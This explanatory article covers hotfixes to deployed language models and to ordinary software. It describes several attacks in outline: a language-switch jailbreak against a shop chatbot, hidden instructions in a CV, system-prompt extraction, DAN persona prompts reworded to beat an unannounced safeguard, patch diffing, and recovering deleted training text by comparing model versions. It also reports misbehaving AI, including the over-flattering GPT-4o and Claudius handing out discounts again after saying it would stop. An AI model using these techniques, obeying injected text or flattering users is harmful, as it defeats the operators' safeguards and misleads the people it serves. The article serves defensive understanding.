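# Quick fixes to deployed language models: what they repair and what they reveal

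## What a quick fix to a language model is

A quick fix to a language model, or hotfix, is a change that a developer makes to a system already in use to stop a fault before anyone has removed its cause. Large language models are the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants. They learn from huge bodies of text to predict what comes next, and further training then shapes them to answer questions and follow instructions. Because no programmer wrote the resulting behaviour, there is usually no faulty line of code to correct when an assistant starts to flatter its users or give out information it should withhold. Finding the cause and training it away can take months, while adding a sentence to the assistant's instructions takes hours.

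A quick fix often stops the complaints, but it may leave the fault in place and help outsiders find it. Software patches have helped attackers find faults for decades. In a practice called patch diffing, attackers compare a program before and after a patch to learn what the patch repaired.

A hypothetical online tea shop runs its chat assistant on a model rented from a large developer. The assistant's instructions include a staff discount code and tell it not to give the code to customers. It refuses when a customer asks for the code in English, but gives it out when a customer asks in French. A real business may have had a worse failure. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa relays a social media post about a small UK business whose chatbot produced a code for 80% off after an hour of persuasion. The customer reportedly ordered goods worth thousands of pounds, and the business cancelled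 the order.

### From the customer's message to the reply

An input filter first checks the message, before the model receives it. The simplest kind is a list of forbidden words. Microsoft tells users of its Foundry service, which hosts models for other companies, that a new entry takes around five minutes to start working. The tea shop could add the French for "discount code" and hide the fault within minutes, and it could delete the entry just as easily. Customers can see which messages the filter stops, though they cannot read the list.

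Every other way of asking still works. The word filters offered by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, match only exact words and phrases, according to its *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. They support English, French and Spanish, and *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that the safeguards are "ineffective" in unsupported languages. A shop relying on these filters could cover French and still have the fault in Portuguese. It would also get false positives, harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, such as a French customer with a valid voucher asking where to type the discount code.

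A safety classifier is an AI system, smaller than the language model, that filters requests and answers by what they are about, so rewording gets past it less easily than it gets past a simpler filter. It also takes longer to fix. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a retrained classifier that the company had ready 18 days after the US government acted on a report of a way to bypass the old one. The new version flagged more harmless coding requests. Developers can widen the range of content a classifier flags to leave a safety margin, or narrow it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter after launch.

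The system prompt comes next. It contains the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. The tea shop's code is in the system prompt, and the most obvious fix would be to add a line there forbidding the assistant to give out the code in French. Edits of this kind take hours. OpenAI finished releasing an over-flattering update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) records that the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday night.

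Removing a line from a prompt is as quick as adding one, once somebody notices that it should go. On 16 April 2026, after several weeks of tests had shown no harm, Anthropic added two short sentences telling its coding assistant to be less wordy. Engineers then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the instruction, in combination with other changes to the prompt, had made the assistant worse at programming, and that the company removed it on 20 April.

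Outsiders can often read these edits. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. It warns that attackers can work out many of the rules without the exact text by sending messages and watching the answers. Fortune (2025) reported that during the flattery episode, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked ChatGPT into revealing its prompt, which he then compared with the version in use after the fix. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) published the differences in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*.

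Anyone who extracts the tea shop's "not in French" line learns that a code exists and that French used to be the way to get it. "Not in any language" would cover more and reveal less. Either way, the code remains in the model's prompt, protected only by the model's habit of following instructions.

The third place for a fix is the model itself, which the tea shop cannot change. Only the developer can retrain it, for instance by rewarding it for keeping secrets in many languages, and that takes far longer than editing the prompt. For example, from GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 and eventually traced it to a reward used in training one playful persona. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), and it still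 showed the pattern when it came out in April 2026.

Outsiders cannot read a retrained model the way they read a prompt. They see only that its answers have changed, unless the model is open-weight, in which case anyone can download and compare its files, and the developer cannot recall the old copies. A developer can undo a round of training only by going back to an earlier version of the model. This is called a rollback, and it is also a fix in itself. OpenAI's rollback of the flattering GPT-4o took around 24 hours. A rollback is easy for users to notice, discards whatever was good in the update, and helps only if the older version did not have the fault. If the tea shop's assistant began giving the code away after a model update, a rollback might stop it, but the code would still be in the prompt.

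An output filter checks the model's reply before the customer sees it. Its machinery and timing are much the same as an input filter's, but it suits the tea shop far better. Customers can ask for the code in endless ways, but the code is one fixed string in both French and English, so a filter that looks for that string will catch it whatever the question was. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study built on a game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot, used this defence in one of its setups. That setup blocked any reply containing the password, and any message containing "password" or "secret".

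An exact-match filter misses a reply that gives the code in an altered form. How much this matters depends on how precisely the shop can state what it forbids. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a model that can produce any finite string of text. It proves that a computable guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a given output breaks the policy. A filter can perfectly enforce "Never print this string" because an algorithm can check for the string. But the shop wants to enforce "Never help a customer work out the code", and nobody has an algorithm for that. The proof doesn't estimate how often real filters fail.

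### Attacks, and the tools within their reach

A customer who writes in French because she is French has found a fault by accident, but a customer who switches to French because English did not work is using a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Most jailbreaks, like this one, get only a narrow kind of request past the safeguards. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests.

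Prompt injection is a different attack, in which the instructions come from material that the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the system follows the instruction. SQL injection, an older attack, inserts commands into a database through an ordinary form field. Programmers can prevent it because a database can keep commands and data strictly separate. A language model has no such boundary, since it receives a single stream of text and predicts the next piece. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection. He also advises against relying on lists of bad phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase.

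He advises limiting what the system can do once somebody has fooled it. These limits apply to the last layer, the tools the model may use, such as those for searching orders, sending email or changing a price. On this view, a model processing text from an outside party should have no more privileges than that party has. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026), a study of how stories can wear down a model's moral reasoning, compares safeguards of this kind. It rates input filters, output checks and limits on tools as all easy to update, but gives only the limits on tools full marks against jailbreaks.

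In the tea shop, the fix at this layer is to take the code out of the prompt and let the checkout apply the staff discount to anyone logged in as staff. OWASP also recommends keeping secrets and permission checks in ordinary software outside the model. This change might take the shop's programmers a few days. The assistant would then have no code to reveal, whatever language a customer used to ask for it.

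### Surface patches and root-cause repairs

A surface patch stops a fault from showing but leaves its cause in place. A root-cause repair removes the cause, such as a reward, a body of training data or a design choice. Most fixes fall somewhere between the two, and the layer at which a fix is applied does not determine where. Retraining the model only on a dozen French requests for discount codes would be a surface patch, however long it took. Deleting the code from the system prompt would be a root-cause repair, even though the edit takes thirty seconds.

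The root cause also depends on whose mistake we are considering. The shop chose to give a chatbot a secret, and the developer supplied a model that is more likely to reveal secrets in French than in English. Every other business that rents the model has the same problem.

Anthropic ran into some of these problems in 2025, when it let a Claude model called Claudius manage a small store in its San Francisco office. Staff persuaded Claudius to give out many discount codes. After one employee questioned this, Claudius said it would stop offering the codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic's *Project Vend* attributes the problem to the model's training as a helpful assistant, and proposes stronger prompting in the near term and perhaps retraining in the longer term.

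For the second phase, the company gave Claudius newer models, better tools and an AI manager. Discounts fell by about 80%. But the manager, which ran on the same underlying model, tripled the number of refunds, doubled the store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Discounts eventually fell partly because of better prompts and partly because customers got tired of asking. Claudius still tended to accommodate people, and staff found other ways to exploit this.

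Surface patches can still be worthwhile. Developers expect single safeguards to fail, so they stack several, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. The tea shop would be wise to block the code in the assistant's replies tonight and rebuild the checkout next week. The risk is that the filter works so well that nobody rebuilds the checkout.

### Three checks, and a question

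A surface patch and a root-cause repair can look identical from outside when first deployed. Three checks help tell them apart.

- Does the fault return under new wording? A changed form of a known fault that uses the same weakness is a variant. Finding one shows that the weakness is still there, while finding none may only mean that the testers did not try the right one.
- Does the fault return when the patch is removed? Usually only the developer can find out. OpenAI made an exception for the goblins: its coding tool, Codex, carried a line in its prompt telling GPT-5.5 not to mention them, and the company published a command that starts the tool without it.
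- Does the fault appear in other models or products? If so, the cause probably lies in something they share, such as training data or a common design.

Applied to the tea shop, the checks come out like this:

| Fix | New wording | Patch removed | Other shops on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter for the French phrase | Leaks again | Leaks again | Still exposed |
| Prompt line about French | May leak in another language | Leaks again | Still exposed |
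| Output filter for the exact code | Leaks only if the reply alters the code | Leaks again | Still exposed |
| Retraining in many languages | Leaks less often | Leaks again on the old model | Safer once they take the new model |
| Code moved to the checkout | Nothing to leak | Leaks only if someone puts the code back | Exposed if they keep codes in their prompts |

The checks show how deep a fix goes, but not whether it helps an attacker. The cases in the following sections all bear on when a fix gives an attacker useful information that the attack itself had not already made public.

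Suppose a customer posts the French trick on a forum and the shop adds its line about French the next morning. Anyone who extracts the line learns nothing that wasn't already on the forum. If the customer had reported the trick privately, the line would be the first public trace of it. Even then, the line would be useful to someone who extracted it only while the underlying problem remained, either because the line sometimes fails or because the trick works just as well in Portuguese. Once the code has moved to the checkout, the shop could safely publish the whole story.

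A fix can also mislead people about the cause of a problem. Readers who compared ChatGPT's two prompts in April 2025 blamed its flattery on a deleted phrase about matching the user's "vibe". Willison noted in an update that OpenAI later confirmed the phrase had not caused the flattery.

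## What a software patch reveals to an attacker

When a company fixes a program that runs on its customers' own computers, it has to send them the fix. Every customer then has two versions of the program, one with the flaw and one without, and so does any attacker who has bought or downloaded a copy. Patch diffing therefore works even if the company has published nothing about the flaw.

Security firms took up patch diffing partly because researchers had stopped explaining the flaws they found. *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a blog post from the security consultancy Errata Security, recalls that researchers used to publish everything, often with a working demonstration. This angered people whose computers were attacked before they could install the patch, and the industry stopped sharing details. The researchers who found the Windows flaw behind Blaster, a worm that spread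 across the internet in 2003, refused to give any details. The post's author was then writing rules for a product that blocks attacks, and could not write one for an attack nobody would describe. So the author's team used a comparison tool called bindiff to find what Microsoft had changed, built their own attack from it, and wrote a rule to block that attack.

Attackers can do the same work for the opposite reason. By 2008 the author expected that someone would have a working exploit (code or data that makes use of a flaw) within 24 hours of the patch for any major flaw. Programmers tend to change as little as possible when they fix a bug, which makes the important differences easier to find. But the tools that build a program can rearrange the rest of it, so an analyst needs some experience and software that ignores the rearrangement.

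### From an added check to an attack

In 2008 Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, showed that a computer could do much of this work by itself. Their definition of the problem starts with a program P, its patched version P′, and a rule φ that judges whether a run of the program is safe. One such rule might be that nothing a user enters may overwrite the part of memory that tells the program where to go next. The task is to find an input x for which

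φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe.

In other words, x does damage in the old program but not in the new one. They called any such x an exploit, and the term soon drew an objection.

They concentrated on flaws that let a program accept inputs it cannot handle safely. Programmers usually fix such a flaw by adding a check that rejects those inputs. An attacker who finds the new check learns where the flaw is and what triggers it.

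Their toy example is a program that takes a number from the user, adds 2 if the number is even or 3 if it is odd, and sets aside that much memory. A computer that stores whole numbers in 32 bits can count up to 4,294,967,295 and then starts again from zero, like the odometer of an old car. If the user enters 4,294,967,294, the program adds 2, gets 0 and sets aside no memory. It then continues running as if it had enough, which can make it crash or, at worst, let an attacker take control of it. Only the three highest numbers have this effect, so random guessing would succeed about once in 1.4 billion attempts.

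The patch adds one line, which lets the program continue only if the sum is larger than the number the user entered. Adding 2 or 3 to a number should always make it larger, so anyone who reads this line will wonder which inputs make that untrue. The three inputs that fail the new check are exactly the ones that break the old program.

For real programs, the researchers used an existing tool to list the checks that a patch had added. For each check, their own software worked out the conditions an input had to meet to reach the check and fail it, and a solver searched for an input that met them. They then ran the unpatched program on that input to see whether it did any damage. The search was difficult because a program can take many routes to the same line. Following one recorded run of the program was quick, but on some routes the check could never fail. Considering every route at once sometimes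 used up the computer's memory. For two of the five Microsoft programs they tested, the only approach that worked was to follow a recorded run part of the way and consider every route from there.

The times below, in seconds, are for the fastest approach that worked on each program.

| Part of Windows | What the generated input did | Comparing the versions | Generating the input |
|---|---|---|---|
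| Memory routine that web pages can reach | Crashed Internet Explorer; took control after repeated attempts | 371.9 | 5.7 |
| Web server filter | Read files in protected folders | 16.6 | 11.6 |
| Network group messaging (IGMP) | Froze the whole machine | 157.1 | 29.1 |
| Graphics (GDI) | Crashed the program; took control after repeated attempts | 109.0 | 10.3 |
| PNG images | Crashed the program; took control after repeated attempts | 27.1 | 104.3 |

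The whole process therefore took between 28 seconds and a little over six minutes. The researchers knew of no public exploit for the web server filter, IGMP or PNG flaws. The filter's flaw closely resembles the tea shop's. The filter protected folders only when the address was written with forward slashes, so anyone could reach them by using backslashes.

The method did not cover repairs that add no check, such as giving the program more memory, and it could work poorly when an input had to fail two new checks at once. The researchers also had to confirm two of the five results by hand.

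Errata Security's post appeared that April as a response to the paper, and called it "a bit overstated". The author listed five jobs in making a finished attack:

- finding what changed;
- working out which inputs to the changed code set off the flaw;
- building a file or message that gets that far into the program;
- turning the fault into control of the machine;
- adapting the attack to each version of the target.

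The author thought the paper automated only the second of these, which was usually the quickest. Getting an input to the right part of the program was usually the hardest.

The objection to the word "exploit" is fair, because the paper's definition includes an input that merely crashes a program, and few criminals would pay for one. But the objection understates the results. One of the generated inputs read files that the server was supposed to protect, and another froze the machine. In three cases the researchers took control by launching the attack repeatedly until the program's memory happened to be laid out as the attack needed. They did not attempt the last task on the list. The author was not reassured in any case, because skilled people were already turning patches into attacks so quickly that saving them a few minutes made little difference.

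### Getting the patch to everyone in time

Brumley and colleagues worried most about the first day after a patch's release. An earlier study of Windows Update had found that it took about 24 hours for 80% of the machines observed to check for a new patch. An attacker who received the patch early and needed only minutes to build an attack from it could reach many of the other machines before they downloaded it.

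The researchers suggested that vendors could disguise their patches by changing a lot of irrelevant code as well. This would have defeated the researchers' own system, but they expected better comparison tools to overcome simple disguises. A writer at Errata Security also predicted an arms race, and added that users already complained about late and faulty patches and that disguising the changes would make both problems worse.

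Encryption looked more promising. A vendor could send out an encrypted patch, wait until most machines had it, and then broadcast a short key that unlocked it everywhere at nearly the same time. But machines that were switched off would miss the key, and users would have to wait for a fix already on their computers, perhaps while a few attackers were using the flaw. The other suggestion was to speed up delivery by having users' machines pass the patch to one another, but the researchers doubted that even this would be fast enough.

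### AI agents that read patches

A language model can guess the purpose of any kind of change, not only added checks. In *Patch2Vuln*, David and Gervais (2026) tested how well this works on 25 pairs of old and new software packages from Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. Twenty of the new packages contained security fixes. Their agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had to name the function (a self-contained piece of a program) that the patch had repaired and the kind of flaw. It worked from the output of tools that take compiled programs apart and compare them, without web access, the source code or the official notice about the update.

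The agent found the right place in 10 of the 20 security updates and named an acceptable root cause in 11. It could sometimes make a sensible guess about the flaw without seeing the code involved. One update to tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic, changed 496 functions, and the tools never passed the relevant ones to the agent. The agent still suggested, plausibly, that the update tightened the checks on the size of incoming data.

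The agent failed to find the right place in ten updates. In six of them, the comparison and ranking tools had left the relevant function out of the code they gave the model, and in a seventh they had left out its surrounding code. The other three failures came from the agent's own reasoning or tests. Better comparison tools would probably have helped more than a better model.

The other five pairs were controls with no security fix. Two contained identical programs, and three contained ordinary maintenance changes, which in one case touched 727 functions. The agent answered "unknown" for all five. This is encouraging, because a model asked to explain a patch might easily invent a flaw. But five controls are very few, and the agent was also cautious about a real security update to libarchive, a library that handles compressed files, answering "unknown" after finding the correct functions.

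None of the runs produced a crash or a finished exploit. A separate round of tests found inputs that made the old and new versions behave differently in two cases, both involving tcpdump, but neither difference amounted to an attack. For Expat, a library that reads XML files, the agent identified the flaw correctly, but none of its 41 test inputs produced a difference. David and Gervais had told the agent not to write working attacks, so the study does not measure whether it could have. The agent may also have recalled some of the flaws from its training data, since the package names were visible and some of the flaws had been public since 2018 or 2019.

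### Attacks that begin before the patch

Attackers often don't need the patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which presents findings from Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins, estimates that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was minus seven days. This measure counts the days from the patch to the first known attack, so a negative number means that the attack came first. The mean was 63 days in 2018–19, 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant*. It fell to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

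These figures include attacks that began before the patch existed, so they don't measure how quickly attackers learn from patches. Attackers who strike a week before the patch must have found the flaw themselves or got it from someone else, and keeping the patch secret would not have stopped them.

An average of minus seven days can include flaws that attackers first used after the patch, so patches may still give something away. For example, if attackers first use one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after its patch, the average is minus seven. Mandiant's data for 2023 show this mixture. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that of 138 flaws disclosed that year and known to have been attacked, attackers used 97 before a patch was available. They first used the other 41 afterwards, most often within a month of the patch and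 nearly always within six months.

The same flaw can attract attackers both before and after it is patched. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before Microsoft patched it in July 2025, and three more groups exploited it after the patches came out. Those three could have studied the patches, but they could also have read public descriptions of the flaw, examined traces of the earlier attacks or received the exploit from another group.

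Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, favour the last explanation for some espionage groups linked to China. They counted 90 zero-days in 2025, meaning flaws that attackers used before a patch was public. They also found that the gap between a flaw's disclosure and its widespread use by several groups was shrinking, and took this as a sign that the groups were developing exploits faster and sharing them. The security company Rapid7 found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to the US government's list of flaws under attack fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025. None of these figures separates attackers who read the patch from those who learned about the flaw another way.

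### Patches that leave the flaw in place

Some zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists, closely resemble flaws that were already patched. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for unknown flaws, has counted how often this happens. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) reports that 6 of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. For the first half of 2022, Stone (2022) counted at least 9 variants of previously patched flaws among 18 zero-days. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) put the total for the whole year at 17 of 41.

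Google gives several possible reasons for the growth in the share. Attackers may be using more variants, vendors may be patching less thoroughly, or defenders may have become better at recognising variants or at catching the attacks that use them. Google thinks the answer is probably a combination of these. The counts include only detected attacks, and Stone doubts that attackers ever used one of the six flaws from 2020.

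Stone calls a patch correct if it completely stops attackers from exploiting the bug, and comprehensive if it also covers every other place that needs the same fix. Vendors often block only the path shown in the demonstration they received. In 2019, for example, attackers exploited a Windows printing component by sending it one type of message. In 2020 they reached almost the same flaw with a different type, and Microsoft's patch for the second attack also failed to close the flaw. One of Apple's iPhone patches checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small.

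The longest series involved JScript, an old part of Internet Explorer. In certain situations the browser lost track of data it was still using and freed the memory that held it. Between December 2018 and January 2020, Google's analysts caught the same attacker using four flaws of this type with the same method of attack. After Microsoft patched the second flaw, the demonstration of it still worked. A new patch in November 2019 fixed that flaw and another variant, but by January the attacker had a further variant, which needed only small changes to the code. The attacks continued because each repair was so narrow. This attacker already understood the weakness, so the patches may have revealed little beyond which versions of the attack had stopped working.

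A fault can also return because somebody undoes the repair. Stone (2022) describes a "zombie" flaw in Apple's Safari browser that programmers fixed in 2013 and reintroduced in 2016. In 2022 it emerged that attackers were using it.

Patch diffing is much more dangerous when the patch is incomplete. Attackers can use the flaw revealed by a complete patch only against people who have not installed it, but an incomplete patch draws their attention to a weakness that still affects everyone, including those who patched promptly.

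AI models now write patches too, and many of these are incomplete. In *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the password-manager company 1Password asked GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to repair six recently disclosed flaws in open-source software. It discarded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked for the official patch. Of the 6,080 left, 26.0% removed the flaw without causing other problems. Another 20.1% removed it but changed something unrelated, for instance by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or did both.

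Even the successful patches were often fragile. In more than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as fixing the flaw, the model tried to block the route to a dangerous operation but left the operation itself unchanged. One of the six flaws was in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, where a user's text could reach a component that would run it as a command. Both models often neutralized particular characters in that text. A proper repair would have replaced the component with a restricted one that could not run such commands, however the user wrote them.

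1Password chose flaws whose repairs involved several files or functions, so the results probably look worse than they would for ordinary bugs. It also used default settings and cost limits, which critics later suggested had limited the models' performance. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the models received only correct information about the flaw, and fell to 15% when they received wrong information about its cause or how to fix it.

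### What two versions of a language model reveal

Comparing a language model before and after retraining can reveal what changed in the training data, even though retraining changes a huge number of numerical settings and adds no readable code.

*Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2019) measures this with a differential score. At each point in a phrase, a language model gives every possible next word a probability. The score adds up how much more probability the new version gives each word of a phrase than the old version does. Phrases with high scores probably come from the data the developer added.

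In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model on 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) of Reddit comments, then retrained it with another 25,000 tokens of messages from a politics newsgroup. When they compared the two versions to search for likely continuations of a single word, a sentence from the newsgroup ranked second. That sentence appeared only six times in the messages and never in the Reddit comments. When they searched with the updated model alone, the sentence did not make the top 10,000.

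If a developer retrains a model because someone has asked for their data to be deleted, the difference between the old and new versions also points to the deleted data, so a privacy request could expose the person who made it. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues note that old versions may survive on the devices of people who are slow to update, or as copies that others have made.

More recently, *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on larger models, though they are still small by today's standards. The paper examined exact unlearning, in which a developer trains the model again without the unwanted data. Researchers had generally considered this the safest way to remove data, since the new model has never seen it. Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the first half of each deleted passage and wanted the second half. The attacker could also compare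 the word probabilities of both versions, or had saved the old model's probabilities before the deletion.

Researchers trained two small models, Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7b, on a standard collection of test passages and then had them unlearn a tenth of the passages. With only the new Phi model, from after the unlearning, the attack recovered 0.4% of the deleted endings word for word. With only the old model, from before it, the attack recovered 10.1%, and with both it recovered 22.4%. The gain for Llama was smaller, from 38.4% with the old model alone to 43.8% with both. Most of Llama's leak was therefore possible without any unlearning, and the deletion increased it.

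Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that developers can weaken the comparison by showing users only some of a model's predictions. A chat window that shows only the finished text, without probabilities, gives an attacker much less to compare. Another defence, differential privacy, limits how much any one piece of training data can affect the model, but it needs much more computation and makes the model less useful.

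Both studies recovered training text, but neither tested whether comparing two versions of a model shows how to get past its safeguards. Their results still matter to a developer that removes dangerous material from a model's training data, because an attacker might want the deleted text itself.

### What carries over to hosted models

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so when the developer changes the prompt, a filter or the model, every user of that service gets the new version without installing anything. Some changes take time to spread, as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o did. Once the change is complete, no user is left on the old version, and an attacker who works out the flaw from the fix can no longer use the original attack on that service, provided the fix works.

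Attackers also have less to compare. They cannot download an earlier version of ChatGPT, so they need to have saved its prompt or some of its answers before the fix, as Pliny the Liberator did with the prompt. xAI publishes Grok's prompts, so attackers don't need to have saved those. A new line in a prompt can be even easier to understand than a check added to a program because it is in plain English, but outsiders have no such line to read when a developer retrains a safety classifier.

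On the hosted service itself, the greatest remaining risk is that attackers will use variants of the original attack. Finding a variant of a software flaw takes skill because the attacker has to find another path through the code, while rewording a request takes almost none. The tea shop's filter for the French phrase is vulnerable to such variants, like the Spring AI patches that neutralized a few characters.

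Other companies' models may have the same weakness, so when one developer fixes it or announces the fix, attackers could be led to services that are still vulnerable. In software, coordinated disclosure is meant to prevent this by having the person who finds a flaw give the affected companies time to act before publishing it. Attackers can easily check hosted models for the weakness by trying the same attack on each competitor's service.

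Older versions of a model pose a similar problem. A business may keep using last year's model because it has tested its product with that one. If the developer still offers the old model but repairs only the new one, the business is like a Windows user who has not installed the patch, and it may not know that a fix exists.

Such delays can last more than a year on Android phones when a fix has to pass through several companies. Beer, a Project Zero researcher, warned in November 2022 that phones from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google were still vulnerable to flaws that the supplier of the affected component had already fixed (Beer, 2022). Google's review of that year describes one flaw in a graphics driver from the chip designer ARM. A researcher reported it in July 2022, ARM released a fix in October, and Google found attackers exploiting the flaw in November. Android's security update did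 not include the fix until April 2023. For another ARM flaw, which attackers were already exploiting when ARM released its patch in January 2022, the delay was 17 months.

Phone makers could eventually send out the fix, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a repaired version and hope that people switch to it. Anyone who compares it with the old version can also see all the probabilities that a chat window hides. An attacker who uses prompt injection needs a victim who still runs the old model, such as a shop that uses it on its customers' emails, but one who just wants a forbidden answer can jailbreak their own copy.

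## The first patches to ChatGPT: persona prompts and repeated words, 2022–2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users soon began sharing ways around its refusals. The best-known prompt asked it to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. A user pasted in a description of the character and then asked a question ChatGPT would normally refuse to answer. Over the next year, OpenAI updated its models and users rewrote their prompts, while researchers collected the prompts and tested them on successive versions.

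### How the prompts spread

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and websites that collect prompts, and in two public datasets. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' labels. Three people then labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and almost always agreed about which were jailbreaks.

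Most of the people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and one Discord user posted 36 jailbreaks in 250 days, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those appeared.

The researchers used software to group prompts with similar wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members, and people shared these for 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the larger families. The original DAN prompt and its close copies first appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, reached other forums and Discord about a month later, and stopped spreading after October, perhaps because OpenAI kept patching against them. These figures show how long people kept posting a prompt, which may be longer or shorter than the time it worked.

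Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest families. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's rules restricted, then asked each model every question five times with each prompt, for 107,250 attempts per model. An attempt succeeded only if the model answered the question. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 68.5% of the time on average, and 99.8% of the time with the best prompt. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

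The same version of GPT-3.5 also answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. That figure overstates the problem, because the 13 kinds of question included political lobbying and financial advice, which the model usually answered. The effect of jailbreaks is clearer for questions about illegal activity. GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of them when asked plainly, 51.7% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best one.

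### What OpenAI's updates changed

OpenAI offered programmers dated versions of its models, so outsiders could try the same prompts before and after an update. Shen and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-3.5. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) ran a smaller test on two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked 100 sensitive questions using a single persona prompt, the most popular on a website where users voted for jailbreaks, and labelled every answer by hand.

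| Test | Model version | Answers to plain questions | Answers with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, average of 55 prompts | GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% |
| | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% |
| | GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, one prompt | GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 2% | 100% |
| | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 8% | 96% |
| | GPT-4, March 2023 | 21% | 78% |
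| | GPT-4, June 2023 | 5% | 31% |

In both tests, the June update to GPT-3.5 barely reduced the success of jailbreaks, five months after the first DAN prompt appeared in public. The November update reduced it greatly. The model still answered questions asked without a jailbreak as readily as before, so OpenAI had apparently not made it more cautious about the subjects of those questions.

Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, inside the jailbreaks that had stopped working. The November version refused those too, so the researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably added an unannounced safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak regardless of the question.

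If so, rewording the jailbreak should have made it succeed more often, and it did. The researchers ran the prompts through a translation program and back, had a language model rephrase them, or added random typos. Depending on the method, the average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, and the best prompt's rate rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Fewer than ten rewordings were usually enough to beat the original prompt. Three prompts from smaller families worked more than 80% of the time without any rewording.

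Even so, the average stayed far below the 68.5% of March. The safeguard was therefore useful against people who copied old prompts, and it even slowed those who altered them blindly. An adaptive attacker, who studies the refusals and rewrites the prompt, would presumably do better than a program that inserts typing errors. The safeguard also compares well with three filters that Shen and colleagues tried on the March version. OpenAI's moderation tool reduced the average success rate by 9.1 percentage points, and the other two by 3.0 and 1.9.

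The June update to GPT-4 looks like a different sort of change, because the model answered fewer of the plain questions as well as fewer of the jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer. Their other results suggest another possible explanation. The June version had become worse at following many kinds of instructions. When asked for an answer in a particular format, for example, it complied 0.5% of the time, down from 99.5% in March. A persona prompt is a long list of instructions, so a model that ignores more of its instructions may ignore some jailbreaks too. The study's results do not distinguish between these explanations.

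### Whether users learned from the fixes

The evidence that OpenAI's updates stopped some jailbreaks is much better than the evidence that users learned anything from the updates. The most suggestive finding about users' learning is that jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, 50% more than ordinary prompts, and that their average length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated models. Shen and colleagues took this as a sign that users were writing longer prompts to get past the new safeguards.

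Three peaks are limited evidence. Prompt length correlated only weakly with success (0.156), and that correlation could be due to chance. From September, most jailbreaks also came from websites instead of Reddit and Discord, so the later peaks may partly reflect the habits of different posters.

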